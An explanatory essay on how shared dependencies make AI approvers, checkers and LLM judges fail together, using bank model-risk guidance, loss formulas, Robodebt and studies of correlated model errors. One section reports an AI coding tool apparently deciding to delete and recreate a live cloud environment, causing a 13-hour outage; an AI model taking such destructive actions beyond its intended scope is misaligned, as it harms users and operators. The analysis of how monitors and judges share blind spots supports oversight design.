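Banks have long used statistical models to set prices and judge borrowers, and their supervisors have had to consider what happens when several models go wrong together. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued the current US guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), on 17 April, replacing their 2011 guidance. It describes assessing model risk "both individually and in aggregate" as sound practice. It defines aggregate risk as the risk that comes from interactions and dependencies between models, from common assumptions, data or methods, and from anything else that could affect several models at once. An effective list of a bank's models should contain enough information to understand both individual and aggregate risk.

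A bank that did this for its language models would end up with something close to the dependency inventory, but the guidance sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly.

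One of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), has since addressed the excluded systems. On 4 November 2026 it issued a framework for the examiners who inspect national banks. Examiners may look at how AI affects a bank's existing risks, but the OCC (2026) says the framework implies no requirement to aggregate the risk from AI. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists reliance on third-party models among the factors that examiners may consider for each use of AI.

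An examiner could therefore ask about the model behind a bank's payments and, separately, about the model behind its customer service. But neither document requires the bank to work out what would happen if both used the same model and it failed.

The rules may tighten. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the regulators planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In October, Cyprus Mail's *Banking regulators step up scrutiny of AI risks* (2026) carried a Reuters report that US regulators were asking banks how they limit, monitor and shut down AI agents, but had not yet told them what to do.

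According to the OCC's framework, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. The April guidance excludes such rules from its definition of a model, but an inventory should include them because two decision classes can share a bad rule as easily as a bad model.

### The fewest faults that can authorise an action

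Neither US document explains how to turn a list of shared items into an assessment. He and Yu propose a simple count for actions that need several approvals, whether from models, fixed rules or people. An analyst lists the root faults that could occur, such as a corrupted file or a defective model, and the approvers that each fault could reach. The count, which He and Yu call the structural cut, is the smallest number of faults that together reach enough approvers to authorise the action.

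Suppose the company has three approvers for its largest invoices and pays if any two of them approve. All three look up the bank account in the same supplier file. One false entry in that file reaches all three, so a single fault could get a payment through, and the cut is 1.

Giving one of the three a different source would not raise the cut, because the other two would still rely on the supplier file and their approval is enough. To raise the cut to 2, the company would have to either ensure that no single fault reached more than one approver, or give one approver a separate source and require all three to approve. Requiring all three would also block more genuine invoices.

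If an action needs m approvals, the cut is the smallest number of faults that can together reach m approvers. It is never more than m, because He and Yu also count each approver's own mistakes as possible faults. If no fault reaches more than r approvers, the cut is at least m/r, rounded up. For example, if an action needs five approvals and no fault reaches more than two approvers, the cut is at least three.

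The definition also implies that adding approvers without raising the number of approvals needed can never increase the cut, because every combination of faults that was enough before is still enough. Discovering a new shared dependency can never increase the cut either. In He and Yu's example, two reviewers must both approve, and they get their data through different interfaces. The cut is 2 until someone finds that both interfaces read the same database, which lowers it to 1. Treating unknown dependencies as shared therefore makes it less likely that the cut is overestimated, though it may be underestimated.

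He and Yu also simulated groups of approvers who shared an observation, such as a reading from a monitoring system. In a two-of-three vote on 450 unsafe proposals, the approvers wrongly authorised 0.4% when the observation was correct and 99.6% when it was faulty. Four other types of shared fault, including a faulty tool and a corrupted document, led to rates between 82% and 98%.

He and Yu programmed the fault to spread, so the jump from 0.4% to 99.6% is not evidence about language models. Each simulated approver that received the bad observation had a fixed, high probability of approving wrongly. If that probability is 94%, the chance that at least two out of three approve is 3 × 0.94² × 0.06 + 0.94³, or about 99%, which matches the value He and Yu calculated in advance. The simulation confirms the arithmetic but does not measure how often a bad observation would mislead a real model. He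 and Yu have prepared 120 tasks to test this but report no results from them.

The simulation is still a convenient way to see how the number of approvers, the number of approvals needed and the reach of a fault combine. These are the rates of unsafe approval once the fault has occurred:

| Approvers | Approvals needed | Approvers the fault reaches | Cut | Unsafe approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
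| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 99.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 86.7% |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11.6% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.2% |

Going from three approvers to five did not help while all of them relied on the faulty source. Limiting how many approvers the fault could reach produced the improvement.

He and Yu then compared changing the models with changing the evidence, again with a two-of-three vote. In the simulation, three copies of one model reading the same faulty evidence approved 97.3% of unsafe proposals, and three different models approved 96.8%. When each copy had its own source and only one source was faulty, the approval rate fell to 6.7%, and using different models as well made no further difference. The approvers also disagreed in about 91% of cases instead of 26%, which would give staff a reason to look at the evidence.

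In this comparison, He and Yu left out faults in a shared model family, so using different models had no fault to protect against. The results therefore don't show that the choice of model is unimportant. He and Yu note that adding such a fault would expose the group that used one model with three sources. Its cut would then be 1, however many files its members read.

The cut also doesn't measure how likely mistakes are. Three approvers who depend on one very reliable file may make fewer mistakes than three who each depend on a different unreliable file, although the second group has the higher cut. Approvers with nothing in common can still be wrong about the same hard case. A missing inventory entry, or a false record of where some evidence came from, can also make the cut look higher than it is.

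When the company samples an approved invoice, the approval and the check act as a two-out-of-two vote. The cut is 1 because the same model does both jobs. Replacing the checker's model would leave the cut at 1 because the two stages would still share other components. The cut would rise to 2 only if no fault in the inventory could affect both stages.

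## How far an error would spread before it is stopped

The dependency inventory shows which decision classes a fault could reach, but not how much harm it would do there. To estimate the harm, someone who knows the work has to answer four questions about each class:

- Can the organisation undo the decision, at what cost, and until when?
- How far do its effects travel beyond the case itself?
- How soon would an error show?
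- How many cases would one fault touch?

These are the questions Proctor uses, and the people who would have to deal with the consequences are the ones who should answer them. For the company, the illustrative answers are:

| | Invoice approvals | Email replies |
|---|---|---|
| Can it undo the decision? | In part: it recovers 40% of the money | Usually, with a second email |
| How far do the effects travel? | Unpaid suppliers may stop delivering | A few customers may leave |
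| How soon would an error show? | In about 30 days, when suppliers' statements arrive | In about 3 days, when customers write back |
| How many cases would one fault touch? | 5% of 333 a day | 5% of 1,667 a day |

It is better to combine the answers to the questions than to treat a weak answer to any one of them as enough to justify scrutiny, as Proctor does. Proctor's rule would require scrutiny of the emails because one fault can affect so many of them, even though each mistake is easy to correct.

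### Why difficulty is a poor guide

Proctor considers a decision's difficulty and its blast radius nearly unrelated, but gives no data. Still, there is good reason to expect difficulty to be a poor guide to blast radius, because the answers to the four questions don't depend on how hard the decision is. For example, a payment that a clerk approves in seconds is just as hard to recover as one that took longer to approve.

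Proctor gives the example of a commodity trading floor, where analysts have wide freedom in how they study the market, which is the hardest work there. Simple instructions, such as a wire transfer or the details of a settlement, are subject to strict limits and need a second person's approval, because one mistyped instruction can lose as much money in an afternoon as a bad analysis loses in a quarter.

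A decision's difficulty affects how often a model makes mistakes, so it belongs in the estimate of how likely a mistake is, which is separate from how much harm it would do.

### From four answers to an estimate

The answers give the inputs to a simple formula:

Loss before detection = decisions per day × share of cases affected × days to detection × unrecoverable loss per case + downstream harm

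Multiplying the first three inputs gives the number of wrong decisions. For the invoices, 333 × 5% × 30 is about 500 wrong payments, worth €1 million. The company loses 60% of each €2,000 payment, or €1,200, so the total loss is about €600,000.

For the emails, 1,667 × 5% × 3 is about 250 wrong replies. At €5 each, mostly for staff time, they cost about €1,250.

The invoice fault costs 480 times as much as the email fault, even though the company handles five times as many emails as invoices. The invoice fault runs ten times as long, and each error costs 240 times as much. A defect in the shared model that affected both classes would cost about €601,000, nearly all of it from invoices. If the sample check also failed, the invoice fault would run for more days, which would raise the estimate.

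These figures leave out downstream harm, which the formula adds separately because it often isn't proportional to the number of errors. One unpaid supplier could hold up an order worth far more than its invoice, while another fifty might only send reminders. If the company can't put a price on such a consequence, it should list the consequence beside the total instead of entering zero.

The formula also assumes that the fault has already happened. To get an expected yearly loss, the company would have to multiply the result by the number of such faults in a year, which it probably doesn't know.

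### Giving ranges

A single figure such as €600,000 is more precise than the company's knowledge justifies. Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, warn that methods for quantifying AI risk are immature and that organisations often have incentives to underestimate it. One precaution is to have someone outside the payments team set a low and a high value for each input.

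The last column below varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values:

| Input | Low | Central | High | Invoice loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per day | 300 | 333 | 370 | €540,000 to €666,000 |
| Share of cases affected | 2% | 5% | 20% | €240,000 to €2.4 million |
| Days to detection | 10 | 30 | 60 | €200,000 to €1.2 million |
| Unrecoverable loss per case | €800 | €1,200 | €1,600 | €400,000 to €800,000 |

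Because the formula multiplies its inputs, the input with the largest ratio of high to low estimates contributes most to the uncertainty. Here that is the share of cases affected, whose high estimate is 10 times its low one. The company can count its decisions, so their number adds little uncertainty.

With 333 decisions a day, setting the other three inputs to their low values gives €53,000, and their high values give €6.4 million. That range is too wide to be much use, and the three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If their uncertainties are unrelated, a standard approximation is to take the logarithm of each high-to-low ratio, square the logarithms, add them, take the square root and convert back. Ratios of 10, 6 and 2 then combine to about 20, instead of the 120 that comes from multiplying them. With the same geometric mean of about €580,000, the range becomes roughly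 €130,000 to €2.6 million.

The uncertainties are probably related, though, because a fault that affects more invoices should be noticed sooner. If a fault made every payment wrong and staff stopped it after one day, the company would lose about €400,000, which is less than the 5% fault costs in a month. The most expensive faults may be those that affect enough cases to cause a large total loss but too few for anyone to notice.

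Even a wide range can be enough for a decision. If the share of emails affected, the days to detection and the cost per email were all twice as high as estimated, the email loss would still be €10,000, well below the lowest estimate for invoices. The company can therefore rank the two classes without better data.

### What containment would save

At the central values, the invoice fault costs about €20,000 a day. The share of cases affected is the least certain input, but the time to detection is easier to change. If staff compared each day's payments with orders and deliveries, and this cut detection from 30 days to 5, the loss would fall to about €100,000.

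A delay before an irreversible step gives the company time to cancel it. If the company approved invoices as usual but waited five days before sending the money, it could cancel the last five days' payments whenever it found a fault. On its own, this would save only €100,000 of the €600,000, because the other 25 days' payments would already have gone out. The delay prevents a larger share of the loss when faults are found quickly. If the company found the fault in five days and waited three days before paying, only two days' payments would go out.

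Staged release means giving a new model version or prompt a small share of the work first. It helps only with faults introduced by a release, and only if somebody could notice them during the trial. If the company tried a faulty version on 10% of invoices for a week, saw nothing wrong and then used it on all invoices, it would still lose about €474,000 by day 30.

| Containment | Full days of loss | Invoice loss |
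|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | €600,000 |
| Five-day wait before payment | 25 | €500,000 |
| One-week trial on 10% of invoices, fault missed | 23.7 | €474,000 |
| Daily reconciliation, detection in 5 days | 5 | €100,000 |
| Daily reconciliation and a three-day wait | 2 | €40,000 |

Payment caps are missing from the table because their effect depends on how a fault changes the payments. The company normally pays out about €667,000 a day. The 5% fault misdirects about €33,000 of that without raising the total, so a cap set above the normal level would not stop it. A cap would stop a fault that added zeros to amounts or paid invoices many times. For misdirected payments, a limit on how much can go to a new bank account would work better.

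These measures also have drawbacks. Reconciliation takes staff time, and delaying payments may annoy suppliers who expect them promptly. But the measures reduce the loss that an independent check could prevent, so the company should estimate their effect before deciding whether to add one.

### Robodebt: a simple rule that ran for four years

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used an automated process to reclaim supposed overpayments of social security. The scheme involved no language model, and its central calculation was a division. According to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the process spread a person's income from tax records evenly over a period and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Anyone who did not explain a discrepancy got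 a debt.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging that income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have been earning while on benefits. The law based entitlement on actual income in each fortnight, which the average could not show.

A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later examined the scheme. According to its overview, in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff had previously used mismatches with tax data to select about 20,000 files a year. They then checked each file and contacted the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. In September 2016 the department went from a limited release with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week. It had not properly evaluated its pilots, in which only about 40% of people made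 contact. Most of the others could expect a debt based on averaging.

Asking three of the four questions before launch would have flagged this class of decisions, because one rule applied to everyone, people had to disprove debts with payslips up to five years old, and the money came out of the incomes of people who often had little else. The fourth question, how soon an error would show, would have raised less concern, since the errors showed early. Newspapers were widely reporting wrong debts by December 2016, and the inquiry concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. In-house lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not fit the law.

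The government kept going until November 2019. By 27 January 2017, the online system had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, and Beach puts the final total at about 433,000. Up to three-quarters of those people therefore got their debts after the problem was public. (The true share is somewhat lower, because the January figure leaves out an earlier manual version.)

The department had plenty of chances to stop using averaging. When people won tribunal cases on the ground that averaging could not prove a debt, it corrected those cases but kept using the method on everyone else. In August 2018, outside solicitors sent draft advice that the method was not permissible, but the department responsible for social security policy neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it.

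A formula that counts harm only until someone finds the fault would miss most of this harm. The company's estimate has the same weakness, because it assumes that payments stop on the day the fault is found. If managers argued for another week over whether to pause them, the delay would add about €140,000. The company should therefore decide in advance who can pause each decision class and on what evidence. The inquiry recommended a clear route to review for people affected by automated decisions, rules open to outside experts, and a body to monitor and audit such systems. These measures would help to expose a fault, but Robodebt's critics had already exposed its flaws and lacked the power to stop the scheme.

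Robodebt also shows how much the formula's last term, the unrecoverable loss per case, can matter. Even though the government agreed to refund the roughly A$751 million it had recovered from 381,000 people, settlements added A$112 million in 2021 and up to A$548.5 million more in June 2026. The New Daily (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the cancelled debts plus the two settlements, so the figure probably counts as a loss about A$1.75 billion that the government had no right to collect.

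The cost to the government does not include the worst harm. The New Daily reports that some people went without food or took their own lives, and Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts. When an organisation ranks a decision class that could do this, it should count harm to outsiders from the start, as well as money. The government expected the wider budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. An estimate of only its own losses would have treated each wrongful debt it collected as a gain.

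An automated system can do similar damage much more slowly. Michigan's unemployment system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and a state review of some of those cases found that 93% of the ones it checked were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) dates the computer's fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, which is about 80 flags a day, a number an office could have handled by hand. The harm came from a very high share of wrong decisions over 22 months, although the reviewed cases may not have been typical of the rest.

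### Amazon's outages

Amazon's recent outages are a harder test because the company disputes much of what newspapers reported. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (November 2025) described an internal memo that steered engineers towards Amazon's own tool. Amazon would keep supporting the outside tools already in use but did not plan to add more.

In mid-December, engineers let Kiro change a system used by Amazon's cloud customers. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard, the tool decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the event affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries.

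Excess permissions explain much of this outage. Employees told the Financial Times, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them. The engineer in December had broader permissions than expected, and the change did not require the usual approval from a second person. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. If the tool chose to delete the environment, "user error" is an incomplete description, but tighter permissions could still have prevented the deletion.

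By Amazon's account, the 13-hour outage had a small blast radius. Another AWS outage, in October 2025, lasted 15 hours but reached more services and customers, taking many customers' apps and websites offline, including ChatGPT.

Amazon's retail site had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. During the longest, which lasted about six hours, shoppers could not check out or see prices, and Fortune (2026) cites more than 22,000 user reports. A briefing note for an internal meeting described a trend of incidents with a "high blast radius" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, the Financial Times found that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, and CNBC reported that a senior executive planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. This friction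 would be a form of containment.

Amazon says the incidents were unrelated, only one involved an AI tool, and none involved code written by AI. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon adds that its systems let the engineering team's error have a broader impact than it should have. It denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

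Even by Amazon's account, the incident is relevant to blast radius because the wiki was a shared source that could have misled another tool or a new employee in the same way. A broken checkout is obvious at once, so faster detection would have helped little. Smaller releases and a quicker way to reverse a change would have helped more.

It is much less clear whether steering engineers to one tool contributed. The blogger elmerdata argues in *When the Firm Becomes the Monoculture* that once a single tool makes a growing share of a company's changes, a mistake in its permissions can recur wherever engineers use it. This is plausible, but elmerdata concedes that two incidents at a company of Amazon's size prove little and that excess permissions are an ordinary access failure. The December outage also came only about three weeks after the memo, which let engineers keep their existing tools.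 To test the argument, Amazon would have to compare the incident rates of changes made with Kiro and with other tools.

Amazon has since opened access to OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. In *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*, Tangermann attributes this reversal to growing employee demand, so the reversal is not evidence that Amazon blamed the outages on reliance on a single tool.

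## Measuring whether systems fail on the same cases

Invoice approvals put far more money at risk than emails, so they are the obvious place for a second check. How much a check would help depends on how often it misses the same bad invoices as the approver. The company can measure this by running both systems on the same invoices, with known answers, and counting the bad ones that both miss.

Suppose the company is considering a checker that runs on another supplier's model. It collects 1,000 invoices that it should not pay, some from its records and some that staff forged for the test, and gives all of them to both systems. An error here means letting a bad invoice through. The illustrative results are:

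| | Checker stops it | Checker misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver stops it | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Approver misses it | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Each of the two systems misses 10% of the 1,000 bad invoices, and they have 50 misses in common. If their errors were independent, they would have about 10 in common.

The checker can save money only on the 100 invoices that the approver misses, and it stops 50 of them. Someone who had tested the checker alone would have expected it to stop 90.

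### From the table to a correlation

The earlier formula for the chance that both systems err, p² + ρp(1−p), assumed equal error rates. If the rates are p₁ and p₂, the covariance is ρ times the product of the two standard deviations, so

P(both err) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

For the company, 0.05 = 0.01 + ρ × 0.09, so ρ is about 0.44.

With more than two checks, it helps to ask how many independent ones they are worth. Suppose n checks have the same error rate p and every pair has correlation ρ. The share of them that err on a case has a variance of p(1−p)(1+(n−1)ρ)/n. For m independent checks, the variance would be p(1−p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent checks:

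m = n/(1+(n−1)ρ).

The approver and the checker are equivalent to about 1.4 independent systems. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so adding more checkers with the same correlation would never give the company the equivalent of more than about 2.3 independent systems.

The effective number does not measure accuracy, so two independent but inaccurate checks count as two. It also does not measure the chance that every check fails on the same case, which is what matters for a payment.

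### Nine judges worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

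All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

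Some of those errors are debatable, because on 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, the "correct" label had less than half of the human votes. But Kohli got a similar result on RewardBench, a test with fixed answers in which judges pick the better of two responses. The correlation was 0.44, which made the nine judges equivalent to 1.99 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, while the best judge alone was right 95.5%.

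At a correlation of 0.44, two judges that each miss 10% of cases would both miss about 5%, not 1%. (The company's illustrative table has the same correlation.)

Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference to the effective number, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Choosing judges from different developers did not help much either, since pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs.

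Correlations vary widely between pairs, though. The correlation was 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different suppliers, but 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. If each model had a 10% error rate, both models would miss the same 6.4% of cases in the first pair and 2.4% in the second. The company could therefore gain a lot by testing several candidates for its checker instead of picking one because it has a different supplier. It would have to test current models, since Kohli's judges are now old.

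*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar correlation, averaging 0.36, among 21 judge configurations that labelled products for online shops. This made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Here the model family mattered more, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The panel did better than any of its members, so a panel can still be useful when its effective number of judges is low.

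### How much comes from a common cause?

Reliability engineers describe shared failure with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from common-cause faults. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies it to AI systems that audit other AI systems.

In their common-shock model, a common-cause fault makes both systems miss a case with probability γ. Otherwise each system misses it independently with probability q. This gives

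p = γ + (1−γ)q and P(both miss) = γ + (1−γ)q².

The beta factor is γ/p. For an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.44, γ is about 4.6% and the beta factor is about 0.46, so nearly half of each system's misses would have a common cause.

In this model, the chance that all checks with the same weakness miss a case is at least γ, however many are added. A single check without that weakness could do better than all of them together.

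Ghanem and Al-Bander compare the 0.46 with the range in IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic systems. They report that the standard gives beta factors of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for diverse equipment. If two systems each miss 10% of cases, a beta factor of 0.05 means that both miss the same case about 1.4% of the time.

The comparison is loose because the standard's figure is a checklist estimate for equipment, while the 0.46 comes from language models answering test questions. The IEC (2010) describes the relevant annex as dealing with hardware-related common-cause failures. Engineers who use it answer 37 questions about eight types of defence and add up the scores, as Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat explain in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*. Ghanem and Al-Bander themselves call the transfer from judges to auditors indicative,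 not established.

### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these comparisons, used a different measure. It covered over 350 models and calculated how often two models picked the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
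|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with about 8. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Together with other features such as size, these factors explained about a third of the variation in agreement between pairs of models on Hugging Face and about 60% on HELM.

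Models from different suppliers can still make the same errors. A model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

They also tested using one model's answers as the answer key for another. A judge marks a wrong answer as right if the judge would have made the same mistake, so the judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. The effect was greatest for models from the judge's own developer or family. The company would have the same problem if it used the checker's verdicts to estimate the approver's error rate.

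The 60% cannot be used as ρ in the joint-error formula because it covers only questions that both models got wrong and does not measure how often that happens. On a yes-or-no decision, two systems that are both wrong always agree, so the measure is more useful when there are many possible wrong answers. If the true amount is €1,700 and one model reads it as €1,200 while another reads it as €7,200, both are wrong, but the company can see from the disagreement that at least one is mistaken.

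Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined both kinds of information in a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

CAPA calculates the observed agreement by multiplying the probabilities that two models give to each option, adding the products for each question, and averaging over questions. The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies as these would show if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than such a pair would, and 1 means they agree completely.

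Two models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly would agree about 81.3% of the time by chance. If they agree 90% of the time, their CAPA is about 0.46. For yes-or-no verdicts with equal error rates, CAPA equals ρ. The company's two systems agree on 900 of the 1,000 invoices and would agree on 820 by chance, so their CAPA is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

An older measure, error consistency, counts two different wrong answers as agreement, whereas CAPA counts them as disagreement. CAPA therefore suits cases where one system checks another, because the differing answers would alert somebody to a problem. Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike.

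### Hard cases can look like a shared defect

These measures don't show why two systems fail together. Software engineers encountered shared failures in N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the programs vote on each output. The method depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander's summary, their 27 programs failed together far more often than independence would predict.

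Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this can happen even if the teams never speak to each other. They gave each input a difficulty, θ, defined as the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. If two programs are picked at random, both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over the inputs gives

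P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance of the difficulty is therefore exactly the excess over independence. It is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 200 of the company's 1,000 bad invoices are blurred scans, and each system independently misses half of the blurred ones and none of the others. Each system would then miss 100 invoices, and 50 of those misses would be on the same invoices. These counts match the company's table, with its correlation of 0.44, even though the systems share no defect.

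Littlewood and Miller later extended the theory to programs built by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. In the extended theory, the covariance between the two sets of difficulties replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If the checker struggled with foreign currencies instead of blurred scans, the two systems might fail together less often than if their failures were independent. This is the theoretical case for deliberate diversity. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, concludes that diversity brings some improvement, but that there is no agreement on how much and that the reliability of any particular system is hard to evaluate.

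Results for two systems cannot distinguish a shared defect from shared difficulty, but results for three or more can help. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who credit the point to Toeda, compared their common-shock model with one in which difficulty varies smoothly between cases. They set both to an error rate of 10% and the same pairwise correlation of about 0.44. The chances that every check misses a case are:

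| Checks | Independent | Difficulty varies | Common-cause fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.20% | 4.65% |
| 9 | practically zero | 0.94% | 4.64% |

Their beta factor of 0.46 is therefore the largest that the measured correlation allows. If difficulty explained all of the correlation, the true value could be zero. A third check would help considerably if the correlation came only from hard cases, but very little if it came from a defect the systems share.

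*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined this for 67 models. A system that always outputs an answer from one of its member models will be wrong whenever all of them are wrong. According to TeckNexus, pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3% of a set of mathematics problems, but the actual figure was 5.2%. An organisation that relies on several checks should therefore count the cases that all of them miss, rather than estimate that number from pairwise correlations.

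### Adjusting for difficulty

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tried to separate question difficulty from other causes of shared errors. Across 395 models and 27,842 questions, the median CAPA between pairs was 0.498. Zinner then fitted an item-response model, a tool from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong from weak test-takers. After this adjustment, the median remaining correlation was −0.018.

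Most of the agreement was therefore consistent with some questions being hard for all the models. The analysis covered only about 4% of possible pairs, because the rest had not answered enough of the same questions. When ten model services answered the same 1,500 new questions, a small correlation of 0.068 remained between different model families. Zinner also grouped models by the questions they failed, and the groups had almost no relation to who developed the models.

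Kohli had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about difficulty. Kohli sorted items into three difficulty levels and found that difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. One likely reason is that Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, while Zinner estimated it from the models' errors. A question that is easy for people but hard for every language model counts as a shared failure in Kohli's analysis and as a difficult question in Zinner's.

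Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that no measure of excess agreement avoids such choices. They reanalyse the two leaderboards used in the study of 350 models, which Garg also worked on. When they added question difficulty to the baseline, much of the excess correlation disappeared and some of it turned negative.

The result also depends on which other models are in the comparison, and comparing only very similar models can hide their similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation between the models seemed to vanish, because a question that all of them failed just looked hard. The correlation between OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right.

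Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so a leftover correlation near zero does not prove that models are independent. They recommend choosing a baseline for reasons that do not depend on the data, trying other reasonable baselines, and investigating any differences. Doing this for the Hugging Face models, they found two clusters that seemed to follow the models' origins instead of their skills, and concluded that some shared behaviour was real. They could not tell whether the same was true for HELM.

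### Wrong evidence and conflicting instructions

Zinner also tested whether models fail together because they use the same evidence. Zinner predicted that giving models different sources would reduce the overlap in their failures more than replacing one model service with another. In both tests, replacing the service reduced it more.

This result can be reconciled with He and Yu's simulation, in which separate sources made nearly all the difference, if separate sources matter mainly when one of them is wrong. He and Yu assumed that a source was faulty, while Zinner's comparison did not deliberately supply wrong evidence. Replacing a service also changed more than the model's developer.

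Another experiment gave models wrong inputs, either the same one for every model or different ones for different models. Sharing the same wrong input modestly increased joint failure in an older group of nine services, although Zinner rates the data as below confirmatory quality. In a newer group of six, the results were too imprecise to show whether joint failure changed.

Severely conflicting instructions had a much larger effect, making joint failure 4.3 times as common (range 3.4 to 5.9). This was a stress test and did not measure how often such conflicts occur in practice. The company should still test for them because its approvals and sample checks use the same payment policy, so a contradiction in that policy could mislead both.

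### Which number does the company need?

The company needs the unadjusted count to decide whether to buy the checker. If both systems pass a blurred forgery, the company pays whether or not they have a common defect. Adjusting the company's table for blurred scans would leave no correlation, but the checker would still miss half of the approver's errors.

The adjusted figure helps in choosing a remedy. A better copy fixes a blurred scan, but if both systems share a defect, such as missing clear invoices in one particular format, a different kind of check makes more sense.

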